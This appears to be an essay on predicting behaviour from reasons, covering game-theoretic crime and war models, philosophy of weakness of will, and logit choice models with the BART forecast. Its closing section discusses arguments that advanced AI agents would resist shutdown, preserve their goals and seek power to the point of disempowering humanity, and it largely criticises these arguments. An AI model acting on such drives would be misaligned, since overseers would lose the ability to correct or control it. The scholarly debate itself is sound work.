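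Rauhut and Junker also simulated the game. Their simulated players used their own past encounters to estimate how often others stole or inspected, without knowing anyone else's payoffs. When they acted on these estimates without error, their average rates of theft and inspection matched the equilibrium. So the result doesn't require anybody to reason about an opponent's incentives. When random noise made up about half of each decision, the rates came close to those of the human subjects. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people's rationality is limited. That is a bold conclusion, because the model's results, as they acknowledge, depend on the kind of noise they chose. Rauhut found that subjects learned only slowly in the game, so they might have come closer to the equilibrium with more than 15 periods at each level of punishment.

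Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory, that paying inspectors more for catching a thief should reduce theft without increasing inspection. In an experiment with 200 subjects, theft fell, but inspection rose. In both experiments, people responded to changes in their own incentives as well as the other side's.

A forecaster who treated the higher punishment as an added reason not to steal would have correctly predicted that theft would fall. But if she had assumed that inspectors would keep checking about 55 per cent of the time, she would have calculated an expected punishment of nearly 14 points against a gain of 5, and predicted that theft would almost disappear. A forecaster who relied on the equilibrium would have predicted no change. The actual fall in theft was between these two predictions.

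### Bargaining before a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) criticises a common explanation that states fight when they expect to gain more from war than it will cost them. Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Both expect to do better by fighting than by giving up the territory, so both have a reason to fight.

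But they could also divide the territory. A prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides would therefore rather accept any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than fight. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c for A and d for B, this *bargaining range* runs from p − c to p + d. Its width is the total cost of the war, because the two sides save that amount by not fighting. The argument assumes that the territory is divisible and that neither side enjoys risk for its own sake.

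Making A stronger does not by itself make war more likely. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A can expect more territory without fighting. The range also doesn't determine which division the two sides will agree on. In the original range, if each side names the share it wants, 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B is an equilibrium, and so is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. If A demands 0.65 while B demands 0.45, the demands add up to 1.10 and cannot both be met.

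Fearon then asks why rational states ever fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. One answer is that they have private information and a motive to lie about it. Suppose B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A would win with probability 0.6, and a 30 per cent chance that A has a secret weapon and would win with probability 0.8. If A has the weapon, it will accept no share below 0.7. B can offer 0.7, which avoids war and leaves B with 0.3. Or B can offer 0.5, which A will accept only if it has no weapon. This gives B 0.5 with probability 0.7 and a war worth 0.1 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.38. B does better on average with the lower offer, despite the 30 per cent risk of war. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* call this a risk-return trade-off. A can't convince B by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would make the same announcement without one to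 get the better offer. Showing the weapon might convince B, but could also help B prepare against it.

States may also fight because they can't commit themselves to an agreement, even when they know all the relevant facts. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year, and that this year accounts for only a tenth of the territory's value. If B fights now, it can expect 0.3 of the total value after its losses from the war. If it waits, it can get at most 0.1 this year. A could then refuse to give it anything next year, because a 10 per cent chance of winning what is left wouldn't justify B's losses from a war. B therefore attacks now. Both sides would prefer a permanent division that gave B 0.4, but A would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

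An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first, but only 0.45 if B attacked first, A would refuse any share below 0.65, while B would refuse to let A have more than 0.55. No division is then safe from attack unless both sides can commit not to strike.

The third possibility is that the stake is indivisible. If only one of two claimants can have a throne, A's share must be 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon took this explanation less seriously than the other two, since states can usually pay compensation or make concessions on another issue. They could also draw lots. A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for each than war. But the loser could still fight instead of honouring the result, so the underlying problem may be commitment.

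*The Causes of War* adds a fourth explanation, that peace can be expensive too. The war between A and B would destroy 0.2 of the value at stake and leave 0.8. If each side had to spend 0.15 on arms to deter the other, peace would leave only 0.7, which is too little to give A the 0.5 and B the 0.3 that each expects from war.

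## Acting against one's own judgement of what is best

Fearon's states always choose what they judge best for themselves, and so do Bea and Carl, but real people sometimes don't. In Ana's first case, the reasons for moving are decisive because they outweigh the reasons against it by 2. She might weigh them correctly, tell her friends that moving would be best, and still intentionally turn the job down.

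Davidson calls an act incontinent, an older word for akratic, if the agent does it intentionally while thinking that she could do something else and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. An akratic act need not put pleasure before duty. In one of his examples, he is comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up might ruin his sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. But he can't shake the feeling that he ought to brush them, and he gets up.

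### Three principles that seem to conflict

Davidson found each of these principles self-evident:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y, and thinks she is free to do either, she will do x if she intentionally does one of them.
2. If someone judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes act incontinently.

Suppose Ana judges that moving would be better than staying. The second principle implies that she wants to move more than to stay, and the first implies that she will move if she intentionally does either. So it seems she can't intentionally stay, and the third principle looks false.

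Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Socrates denied that anyone knowingly takes the worse course, and R. M. Hare's theory implies that nobody can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that, for Hare, judging "I ought to do this" commits a person to the command "Let me do this", and nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if she can. On Hare's view, if Ana stays, either she was psychologically unable to go or she meant only that most people would say she ought to.

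Both things happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin described helping himself to two portions of an ice-cream dessert divided into one portion per diner. He did so without snatching or gobbling, and observed that we often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Hare's theory would also be of little use to a forecaster. If Ana says moving would be best and then stays, Hare can always reply that she didn't really think so or couldn't help it.

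### Davidson's two kinds of judgement

Davidson keeps all three principles and argues that they only seem inconsistent because we misunderstand how people reason about conflicting considerations. Suppose we treat Ana's reasons as general rules, such as "a better-paid job is better" and "a job near one's parents is better". One rule implies that moving is better than staying, and the other implies the opposite. Ana would then contradict herself whenever her reasons conflicted, even if she did what she judged best.

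The same problem comes up in weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red sky at night makes it almost certain that there will be no rain. If we see both, we can't conclude that it will almost certainly rain and almost certainly not rain. We should say only that rain is likely *given* the barometer and unlikely *given* the sky. Davidson treats reasons for action in the same way and writes such judgements in the form

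pf(a is better than b, r)

where r is a consideration and "pf" stands for prima facie. Ana can judge that moving is better given the pay and that staying is better given her parents, and these judgements don't conflict.

She can then replace r with e, everything she considers relevant. The result, pf(moving is better than staying, e), is her judgement of what is best all things considered. But this judgement is still conditional on e, so it doesn't logically imply the unconditional judgement that moving is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a detective who sees that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard is guilty.

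Davidson's second principle applies only to unconditional judgements, while his definition of incontinence applies to all-things-considered judgements. Ana can therefore judge that moving is better given everything she has considered, yet stay without concluding unconditionally that moving is better. All three principles are then true of her.

Davidson thinks Ana can weigh everything and still not draw the conclusion, because a person's beliefs and values can cause her to reject a course of action even when she thinks they support it. She then breaks what he calls the principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best given all the available relevant reasons. He models it on a rule of scientific reasoning that Hempel defended, which is to believe whatever hypothesis the total evidence supports. Ana is irrational if she stays, but she doesn't contradict herself. She has a reason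 to stay, since her parents live nearby, but no reason to let it prevail over what she takes to be better reasons to go.

Many philosophers think this solution leaves out the most troubling cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend supposes that Sam must think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid, and that he thinks it would be best to abstain even though he is drinking. Sam seems to have drawn the unconditional conclusion that abstaining is best, but Davidson's first two principles imply that he can't have done so.

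Even if Davidson is right about Sam, his account does little to help a forecaster. He holds that a person's unconditional judgement reliably leads to action, but it is hard to tell beforehand whether she has made one. Ana would probably say "moving would be better" whether or not she had made that judgement.

### When judged weight and motivational strength differ

In *Akrasia, reasons, and causes*, Alfred Mele (1983) rejects the second principle. He argues that people can judge one option better and still be more strongly motivated to take another, and that what they do also depends on how self-controlled they are. Davidson had already allowed that the reason with the most causal force may not be the one the agent considers best. Mele applies this to unconditional judgements, so he can accept Sam's description of himself.

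*Weakness of the Will* (Mele, 2005) explains how what we most want to do can differ from what we judge best. We usually decide what is best by evaluating the things we want. But the strength of a desire also depends on how soon we could satisfy it, how vividly we see or imagine its object, and what we attend to. These factors can make a desire stronger without making us think any better of what we desire.

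Suppose Ana thinks that living far from her parents counts 5 points against moving. On the evening she has to answer the firm, she is sitting at her parents' kitchen table, and the thought of leaving them affects her as strongly as a reason worth 8 points would. If her other reasons move her as much as she thinks they should, her judgement favours moving by 2 points, but her motivation favours staying by 1. Someone who relied on her ratings of her reasons would correctly conclude that she thinks moving is better, but would wrongly predict that she will move.

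Mele also describes two boys, Alex and Bob, who plan to become blood brothers by cutting their palms and shaking hands. Alex judges it best to go ahead at once and decides to do so, but stops when he sees the knife close to his skin. He hasn't changed his mind about what is best, and is annoyed with himself for losing his nerve. He tries again without looking, and succeeds. His judgement was the same on both attempts, so nobody could have predicted the difference from it alone.

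Looking away is one technique of self-control. Mele suggests others, such as promising oneself a reward or picturing a slice of chocolate pie as chewing tobacco. Two people with the same judgements and initial desires may therefore act differently if one is better at using these techniques.

Sarah Buss and Sergio Tenenbaum worry that this makes akrasia too much like compulsion. If a desire can move Ana to act against everything she thinks, perhaps she can't help acting on it. Mele replies that few desires are irresistible, and that people who give in could often have used techniques for self-control they already know. He also treats a person's judgement as more than one influence among others. According to *Backsliding*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book, he thinks that we move from judgement to intention by default, unless an opposing motivation prevents this.

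An agent's judgement may also be mistaken. Nomy Arpaly imagines a student called Emily, who has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents don't suit the subject, but she discounts all this whenever she reconsiders her plan. If she impulsively quits, she acts against her own judgement but in line with the weightier reasons. Arpaly argues that quitting could even be rational. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still faulty, because she ignores her own conclusion. Her mood may predict what she will do better than her opinion of the programme does.

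### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have misidentified weakness of will. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) describes a man who is convinced that he should stop eating meat but keeps eating it. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time, he is weak-willed. If he has never intended to stop and cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent, he is akratic, but most of us wouldn't call him weak-willed.

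Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat. A resolution is an intention formed partly to withstand later temptation. The definition includes "unreasonably" because some resolutions are not worth keeping. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, may sensibly drink after one. The experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that ordinary usage is looser than either account, and that several factors affect whether people apply the phrase.

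Weakness of will in Holton's sense can make a prediction wrong even when the agent never acts against her own judgement. On Monday, Ana judges it best to move and resolves to sign the contract on Friday. By Friday she is frightened and has persuaded herself that staying would be better, so she stays. She does what she judges best on both days, but anyone who relied on her Monday judgement would have wrongly predicted that she would sign.

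Holton thinks people keep their resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. They may remind themselves of what they resolved and why, but if they reconsider while temptation is strong, their judgement is likely to shift. He draws on Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell at any time for one cookie or wait until an adult returned and get two. Children who could see the cookies waited much less successfully than those who couldn't, even when the cookies they saw were the reward for waiting. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap.

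Holton also argues that will-power is a separate faculty that works like a muscle, tiring with use but growing stronger with training. He points out that reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are depressed, anxious or tired. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that researchers have increasingly questioned the idea that exercising will-power depletes it, and that people with good self-control may simply have habits that keep temptation away. Holton's advice against reconsidering doesn't depend on the comparison with a muscle.

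### From intention to behaviour

Psychologists have measured how closely intentions correlate with behaviour, but most of their studies can't show whether the intentions caused the behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53, so differences in intention account for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. But people who already run every week tend both to intend to run and to run, so part of this correlation may come from habit.

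Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group. In each experiment, the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions, and the researchers then compared what the two groups did. Webb and Sheeran measured the effects on intentions and on behaviour by *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

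| Outcome | Average effect (*d*) | Share of the control group that the average treated person exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of intention | 0.66 | about 75% |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | about 64% |

The percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve. If there were no effect, both would be 50 per cent. So strengthening intentions changes behaviour, but by less than it changes the intentions. McDermott contrasts this result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, who found a weaker link in experiments on physical activity.

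Because *d* compares groups and doesn't count kept intentions, dividing 0.36 by 0.66 doesn't show that people carry out 55 per cent of their intentions. The treatments may also have affected behaviour in other ways, for instance by teaching people how to exercise. In that case, the stronger intentions caused only part of the 0.36.

The gap between intention and behaviour does not measure akrasia either. Someone who intends to exercise but doesn't may have forgotten, fallen ill or sensibly changed her mind. Some akratic people never form the intention. Mele describes a smoker, Joe, who has concluded that it would be best to quit by midnight. When his partner asks whether that is his New Year's resolution, he says that he still has to decide to quit. If Joe goes on smoking, a study comparing intentions with behaviour would find no gap.

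*If-then plans*, which psychologists call implementation intentions, are meant to help people who have an intention but don't carry it out. A person who intends to exercise more might decide, "If it is seven o'clock on a weekday, I will put on my running shoes." Because she has settled the time and the first step in advance, she is less likely to miss the opportunity or reopen the question while she is still in bed. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, a meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), found that such plans help people achieve their goals, and Holton cites evidence that resolutions without them are far less effective. Such a plan does little for Joe until he decides to quit.

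### What an average effect implies about one person

Suppose half of a control group exercise in a given week. If a treatment has an effect of 0.36, and we again assume a bell curve, about 64 per cent of a treated group will exercise. If we know nothing else about a treated person, we should put the chance that she exercises at 64 per cent rather than 50. But if only 10 per cent of the control group exercise, an effect of the same size raises the rate to about 18 per cent, so she probably won't exercise. We therefore can't predict what she will probably do from the size of the effect unless we also know how often similar people act without the treatment.

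Even when we know both figures, we can't tell whether the treatment would make a difference to her. A rise from 50 to 64 people in every 100 could mean that 14 started exercising because of the treatment and nobody else was affected. It could also mean that 24 started and 10 gave up, perhaps because they resented being told what to do.

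## What can be forecast from an agent's reasons

We could estimate a treated person's chance of exercising at 64 per cent without knowing any of her reasons. When we start from her reasons instead, what we can predict depends on how much we know about them.

| What we know | What we can predict |
|---|---|
| The agent has a reason for the act | Which acts would make sense, and usually the direction in which a stronger reason would change behaviour |
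| How she ranks her options | What she will choose if her favourite option is not available |
| How much each reason counts, and how much other factors affect her choice | The probability of each option |
| The same, plus the number of occasions and how closely they are linked | Whether anyone will act, and roughly how many will |

### Direction and ranking

If we know only that the pay is a reason for Ana to move, we can understand why she moves if she does. We can also predict that, other things being equal, a higher offer would make her more likely to move. This prediction can help the firm decide whether to improve its offer, and we can make it without knowing how much each of her reasons weighs. But a stronger reason can make an act ten times as likely and still raise its probability only from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent.

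Even the predicted direction of a change in behaviour can be wrong, because other things may not stay equal. The fine in Haifa gave parents a new reason to be punctual, but it seems to have changed their other reasons too, and more parents came late. In the inspection game, a higher fine doesn't reduce speeding, because the police cut their patrols. A change can also strengthen the case for an alternative. If pay rises throughout the new city, Ana has a stronger reason to accept the firm's offer, but she may have an even stronger reason to turn it down and look for a better job there.

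We can predict more if we know how Ana ranks her options. Suppose she prefers a post in her own city to the distant job, and the distant job to staying put. We can predict that she will take the local post, and that she will move if the local firm withdraws it. But suppose she has to answer the distant firm while she has only an even chance of getting the local post. We can't predict her answer from the ranking alone, because it depends on how much better she thinks the local post is.

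### From weights to probabilities

According to the additive formula, Ana always moves when the balance is +2 and always stays when it is −1. Real choices are less regular, partly because nobody can list and measure everything that affects them. Economists deal with this by using *random utility models*, which divide the value of an option into a part V that the observer can estimate and a part ε that he can't:

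U(a) = V(a) + ε(a)

Ana moves if the total is higher for moving than for staying. We don't know the values of ε, but if we assume how they are distributed, we can calculate how likely it is that moving comes out ahead. Let d be V for moving minus V for staying. The best-known version, the *logit* model, gives

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. If d is 0, the probability that she moves is 50 per cent. At d = 2 it is 88 per cent, and at d = −1 it is 27 per cent. So in her first case she still has about one chance in eight of staying.

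These percentages are right for Ana only if one of her points equals one unit on the model's scale. How many units a point is worth depends on the size of the random part. If other factors matter more, so that a point is worth only half a unit, the probabilities are 73 and 38 per cent. If a point is worth three units, they are 99.8 and 5 per cent. To predict what she will do, we therefore need to know how many units a point is worth as well as the balance of her reasons.

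Under the formula, a stronger reason changes the probability most when the options are nearly evenly matched. Adding one unit to d raises the probability from 50 to 73 per cent if d was 0, but only from 88 to 95 per cent if d was 2, and from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent if d was −5.

The economist Daniel McFadden won a Nobel prize for developing the logit model into a practical tool. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, a Spanish translation of his Nobel lecture, traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people compare stimuli they perceive with random error. Jacob Marschak later applied this to economics by treating the stimuli as levels of satisfaction. McFadden proved that the logit formula corresponds to one particular distribution of independent random terms.

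McFadden attributes much of the randomness to the observer's ignorance. In a paper in *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* (Brown 1978), he describes commuters who have the same travel times but different attitudes to privacy. One takes the bus and another drives, and each chooses what is best for him. On this interpretation, a probability of 88 per cent means that 88 out of 100 people who look just like Ana to us would move, and each of them might make the same choice every time. But it could also mean that Ana herself would move on 88 out of 100 occasions, depending on her mood or on whether she is sitting at her parents' kitchen table. If we see each person choose only once, we can't tell which interpretation is right.

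We can estimate weights from past choices by using the formula in reverse. Suppose half of the people who receive a job offer accept it. If an extra $5,000 raises that share to 73 per cent, it adds 1 unit to d. If putting the job 100 km further away lowers the share from 50 to 40 per cent, it subtracts about 0.4 units. So 100 km counts about as much as $2,000. Real options differ in many ways at once, so researchers use a computer to find the weights that would have made the observed choices most probable.

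### The forecast for San Francisco's BART railway

In the early 1970s, while the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was being built around San Francisco, McFadden saw a chance to test whether weights estimated from people's choices between cars and buses could predict how many would use a new railway. Officials forecast in 1973 that BART would carry about 15 per cent of all trips to work. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, says that planners based this forecast loosely on "gravity" models, with some boosterism added. A gravity model divides a city into zones and assumes that travel between two zones grows with their size and falls as the travel time between them increases.

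McFadden's team instead used data on 771 individual commuters from before BART ran across the bay. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 reached a bus by car. The model included travel times, costs relative to wages, and household characteristics such as the number of cars per driver. A minute of walking counted as much against a bus journey as 2.7 minutes of riding. Ten extra minutes of walking per day roughly halved the odds that someone would take the bus rather than drive.

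The team then used these weights to predict the choices of 631 commuters in 1975, when BART was running. They worked out what each commuter's journey would involve by each means of transport, calculated the probability of the commuter choosing each one, and added up the probabilities. They also had to guess how BART compared in ways they hadn't measured. For example, they assumed that driving to a BART station had the same unmeasured advantages and drawbacks as driving to a bus stop.

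| Means of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The prediction for BART was almost exactly right, while the official forecast was more than twice the actual share. Such overestimates were common. Voulgaris (2019) cites a 1989 study by Don Pickrell, which found that forecast ridership for ten federally funded rail projects in the United States exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65 per cent.

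The model predicted how many people would use BART much better than it predicted which people would. On average, it assigned a 29 per cent chance of taking BART to the 39 people who did, and a 5 per cent chance to everyone else. So it could identify likelier passengers, but it still predicted that most of the 39 would travel some other way.

McFadden acknowledges that he was lucky to get so close. The prediction had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so an actual share between about 1 and 11 per cent would have been unsurprising. That range excludes 15 per cent, but his 1978 paper reports that the model failed a statistical test of whether it could explain the 1975 data.

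A more serious problem appeared when Kenneth Train, who worked with McFadden on the project, tested the same model with walking, bus and car as the ways of reaching BART. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, reports that the model predicted a total BART share of 12.3 per cent, when the actual share was 6.8 per cent. It predicted that 7.5 per cent of commuters would walk to BART, but only four people (0.6 per cent) did. The predicted total share falls to 6.3 per cent only when these four people and the option of walking to BART are left out.

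Train had evidence for treating that option separately. When he fitted a model to the choices people made in 1975, he found that walking to BART had drawbacks that walking to a bus didn't have and that the measured variables didn't capture. But nobody could have learned this from choices made before BART opened. A forecaster who had included all three ways of reaching the stations would have predicted 12.3 per cent, only a little better than the official forecast.

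Some of the errors probably offset one another. McFadden says that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and underestimated how much access by car or bus would matter. In Train's full test, the model predicted that 3.9 per cent of commuters would reach BART by car, but 5.2 per cent did, which offset a small part of the error about walking. The team also took their walking times to bus stops from a plan for the 1980 network, which had more bus lines than existed in 1975. This made buses look more convenient than they were and probably drew some predicted passengers away from BART, whose predicted share might otherwise have been slightly higher than 6.3 per cent.

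### Unlikely acts and many occasions

An act that is very unlikely on any one occasion can be likely to happen eventually. Suppose 1,000 shop assistants each have one chance to take cash from an unwatched till. They all have a reason to take it, since they could use the money, but their reasons against stealing are much weightier, and the probability that any one of them steals is 0.1 per cent. If their choices are independent, the probability that at least one of them steals is

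1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. The owner should expect a theft, although for every single assistant she should predict, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that he won't steal. With 100 assistants, the probability of at least one theft is only 10 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 95 per cent.

Even a weak reason can support a forecast that someone will act, if enough people have it. If 1,000 employees see an advertisement for better-paid work in another city, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of applying, the advertiser can be practically certain of getting at least one application and should expect about 20. Davidson's doubts about predicting acts from single reasons don't count against this forecast, because it is based on the rate at which people apply and not only on their having a reason to.

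But the result depends on that rate. If the chance that a given assistant steals is 0.01 per cent, the probability of at least one theft among 1,000 falls from 63 to 10 per cent. Such a small probability is hard to measure from a few hundred observed choices, and a formula that fits common choices well may be badly wrong about rare ones. In the logit model, a probability of 0.1 per cent corresponds to a d of −6.9. Replacing the logit curve with a bell curve of the same spread, as in Thurstone's approach, changes the results for Ana only slightly, from 88 and 27 per cent to 86 and 29 per cent. But at −6.9 the bell curve gives only 0.007 per cent, and the probability of at least one theft among 1,000 assistants is about 7 per cent instead of 63.

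The assistants' choices may also be correlated. In an extreme case, they all respond to the same circumstances in the same way, so either all of them steal or none do. The probability of at least one theft is then just 0.1 per cent, but if it happens, there will be 1,000 thefts. In a less extreme case, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a rumour that the shop is about to close without paying anyone, that each assistant would then have a 10 per cent chance of stealing, and that nobody steals otherwise. The average risk per assistant is still 0.1 per cent and the expected number of thefts is still one, but there is a 99 per cent chance of no thefts and a 1 per cent chance of about 100. If the assistants acted independently, the chance of even ten thefts would be less than one in a million.

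For a given average risk, then, links of this kind make it less likely that anyone acts but more likely that many do. An owner who cares mainly about whether any theft occurs should worry less if her assistants are alike, while one who could survive ten thefts but not 100 should worry more.

Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose the owner thinks that either every assistant has a 0.2 per cent chance of stealing or none would ever steal, and that the two are equally likely. Her average estimate for each assistant is 0.1 per cent, but the probability of at least one theft is 43 per cent rather than 63. If the first few hundred occasions pass without a theft, she should become more confident that her assistants are honest.

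Similar reasoning applies when one person faces the same choice many times. If a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing on a given day means that an assistant has rare, independent lapses, he has a 63 per cent chance of stealing at least once in 1,000 days. If it means that one assistant in 1,000 is a thief who steals whenever he can, a given assistant's chance of ever stealing remains 0.1 per cent, however many days he works. The forecast for repeated choices therefore depends on whether the random term stands for changes within a person or differences between people.

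### When estimated weights no longer apply

A new option can make estimated weights misleading even if none of the weights has changed. With several options, the logit formula becomes

P(a) = e^V(a) / [e^V(a) + e^V(b) + e^V(c) + …]

Under the logit formula, adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the existing ones, which economists call *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. McFadden's 1978 paper shows how this can go wrong. Suppose shoppers are evenly divided between a city centre and East Mall, and a North Mall opens that is just like East Mall and equally far away. We would expect the mall shoppers to split evenly between the two malls, so that the centre keeps 50 per cent and each mall gets 25. The formula instead gives each place a third, because it keeps the centre and East Mall equal.

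A forecaster who knows more about the shoppers can reduce the error. Suppose half of them choose East Mall 95 per cent of the time and the other half choose the centre 95 per cent of the time. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the centre 46.5 per cent and each mall about 27 per cent, which is much closer to what we would expect. The formula is still wrong within each group, but adding a new mall now barely changes the forecast for the group that prefers the centre.

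The assumption of independence from irrelevant alternatives was probably not the main reason for the poor prediction about people walking to BART. Train tried two models without it, and they overestimated the use of public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the logit model. The larger problem was that researchers couldn't learn about some features of the new option from people's earlier choices. McFadden says that researchers have since become much better at forecasting demand for new products by asking people what they would choose in carefully described hypothetical situations.

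Weights estimated from small stakes may also not hold for larger ones. Suppose Ana earns $30,000, and her past choices show that a raise of $5,000 is worth 1 unit to her. A firm now offers her $50,000 more to work at a remote mine, and her reasons against going add up to 8 units. If each extra dollar counts the same, the $50,000 is worth 10 units, d is 2, and she has an 88 per cent chance of accepting. But if the value of income grows with its logarithm, the $50,000 is worth only 6.4 units, and her chance of accepting is 16 per cent. Both assumptions fit her response to the $5,000 raise equally well, so we would need to see her response to larger raises to choose between them.

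A third difficulty arises when a forecaster uses the weights to choose a policy and the people affected respond to it. Suppose that each year 50 employees of a firm receive outside job offers and 40 of them leave. The firm decides to match every outside offer, expecting to keep those 40. But employees notice that an outside offer is now a way to get a raise, and the next year 200 of them obtain offers, including many who never wanted to leave. The firm's estimate that four in five employees with an outside offer will leave was accurate only while employees had no other use for such offers.

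In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to the models that governments used to compare economic policies. His argument, which Marcellino and Salmon quote, is that the models describe decision rules that were best for people in the circumstances at the time. Since the best rule depends on the circumstances, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. If a government raises inflation to lower unemployment, workers and firms may come to expect the inflation and allow for it when they set wages, and the old pattern then breaks down.

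The Lucas critique applies to rules of behaviour, but the weights behind them may stay the same. The employees in the example care about pay as much as they did before. If the firm had estimated how much they cared and how much trouble it was to get an outside offer, it might have predicted that many would look for one. Some economists responded to Lucas by trying to estimate people's underlying aims and then working out how they would act under a new policy. Marcellino and Salmon report that many economists accept the critique almost without question, while many others ignore it.

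Announcing a forecast can also change what people do. Suppose 2,100 people would drive to work if they expected an empty road, but for every 100 cars in the traffic forecast, 40 of them take the train instead. If the forecaster announces 2,100 cars, only 1,260 people will drive. If he announces 1,500, 600 people will take the train and 1,500 will drive, as forecast. But to find that number, he has to know how drivers respond to forecasts, and he can't learn this from records made before anyone published forecasts.

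## Whether a reason to seek power predicts power-seeking in AI agents

McFadden could estimate how many commuters would use BART because he had records of what commuters had chosen before it opened. No such records exist for AI agents far more capable than today's, so some researchers have tried to predict their behaviour from a reason that almost all of them would have, whatever their goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged, unless somebody explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any *final goal*, which is something an agent wants for its own sake.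 On this view, a superintelligent agent could want only to calculate the digits of pi, but it would still calculate more digits if it had more computers and nobody switched it off. Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that certain means would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Joe Carlsmith and others later applied this to power, since survival, resources and technology all increase an agent's ability to get what it wants.

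### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis and adds a third, which he thinks any argument for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, they are:

1. Power would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

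If power is as useful as the first claim implies, most AI agents have an instrumental reason to get it. The other two claims are predictions about what those agents will do.

Thorstad uses a bank robbery to show that the predictions need separate support. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so he has a pro tanto reason to rob a bank. But he wouldn't rob one tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, which give him weightier reasons not to. We can't reliably predict what he will do just from knowing that he could use the money, any more than we can predict what Ana will do just from knowing about her pay.

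Even if we know that an agent will pursue something, we don't know how far it will go. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. This is partly because they fear failure, but also because most people don't find ruling the world appealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without obliterating every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

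Gallow's 2023 draft *Instrumental Convergence?* gives another reason to doubt that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Suppose power is worth 10 points to an agent, and an attempt to get it has a 20 per cent chance of success and loses the agent 3 points either way. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 points on average, so the agent does better not to try.

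Defenders of the convergence thesis reply that a superintelligent agent would face much lower costs than we do. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the agent's costs will be low is already assuming something about what it wants. I think he is only half right, because an agent's chance of success depends largely on its abilities, so a more capable agent would have better odds whatever it wanted. With a 90 per cent chance of success and a cost of 1 point, the same attempt is worth 8. But greater intelligence would not by itself reduce an agent's dislike of harming people.

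### How badly misaligned the agent would have to be

Thorstad cares about other people, so he doesn't rob banks, but an AI agent might not care about them. Many writers therefore argue from *misalignment*, which roughly means that an AI system has goals its designers didn't intend or that people would find undesirable. Thorstad replies that the danger depends on how misaligned the system is. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

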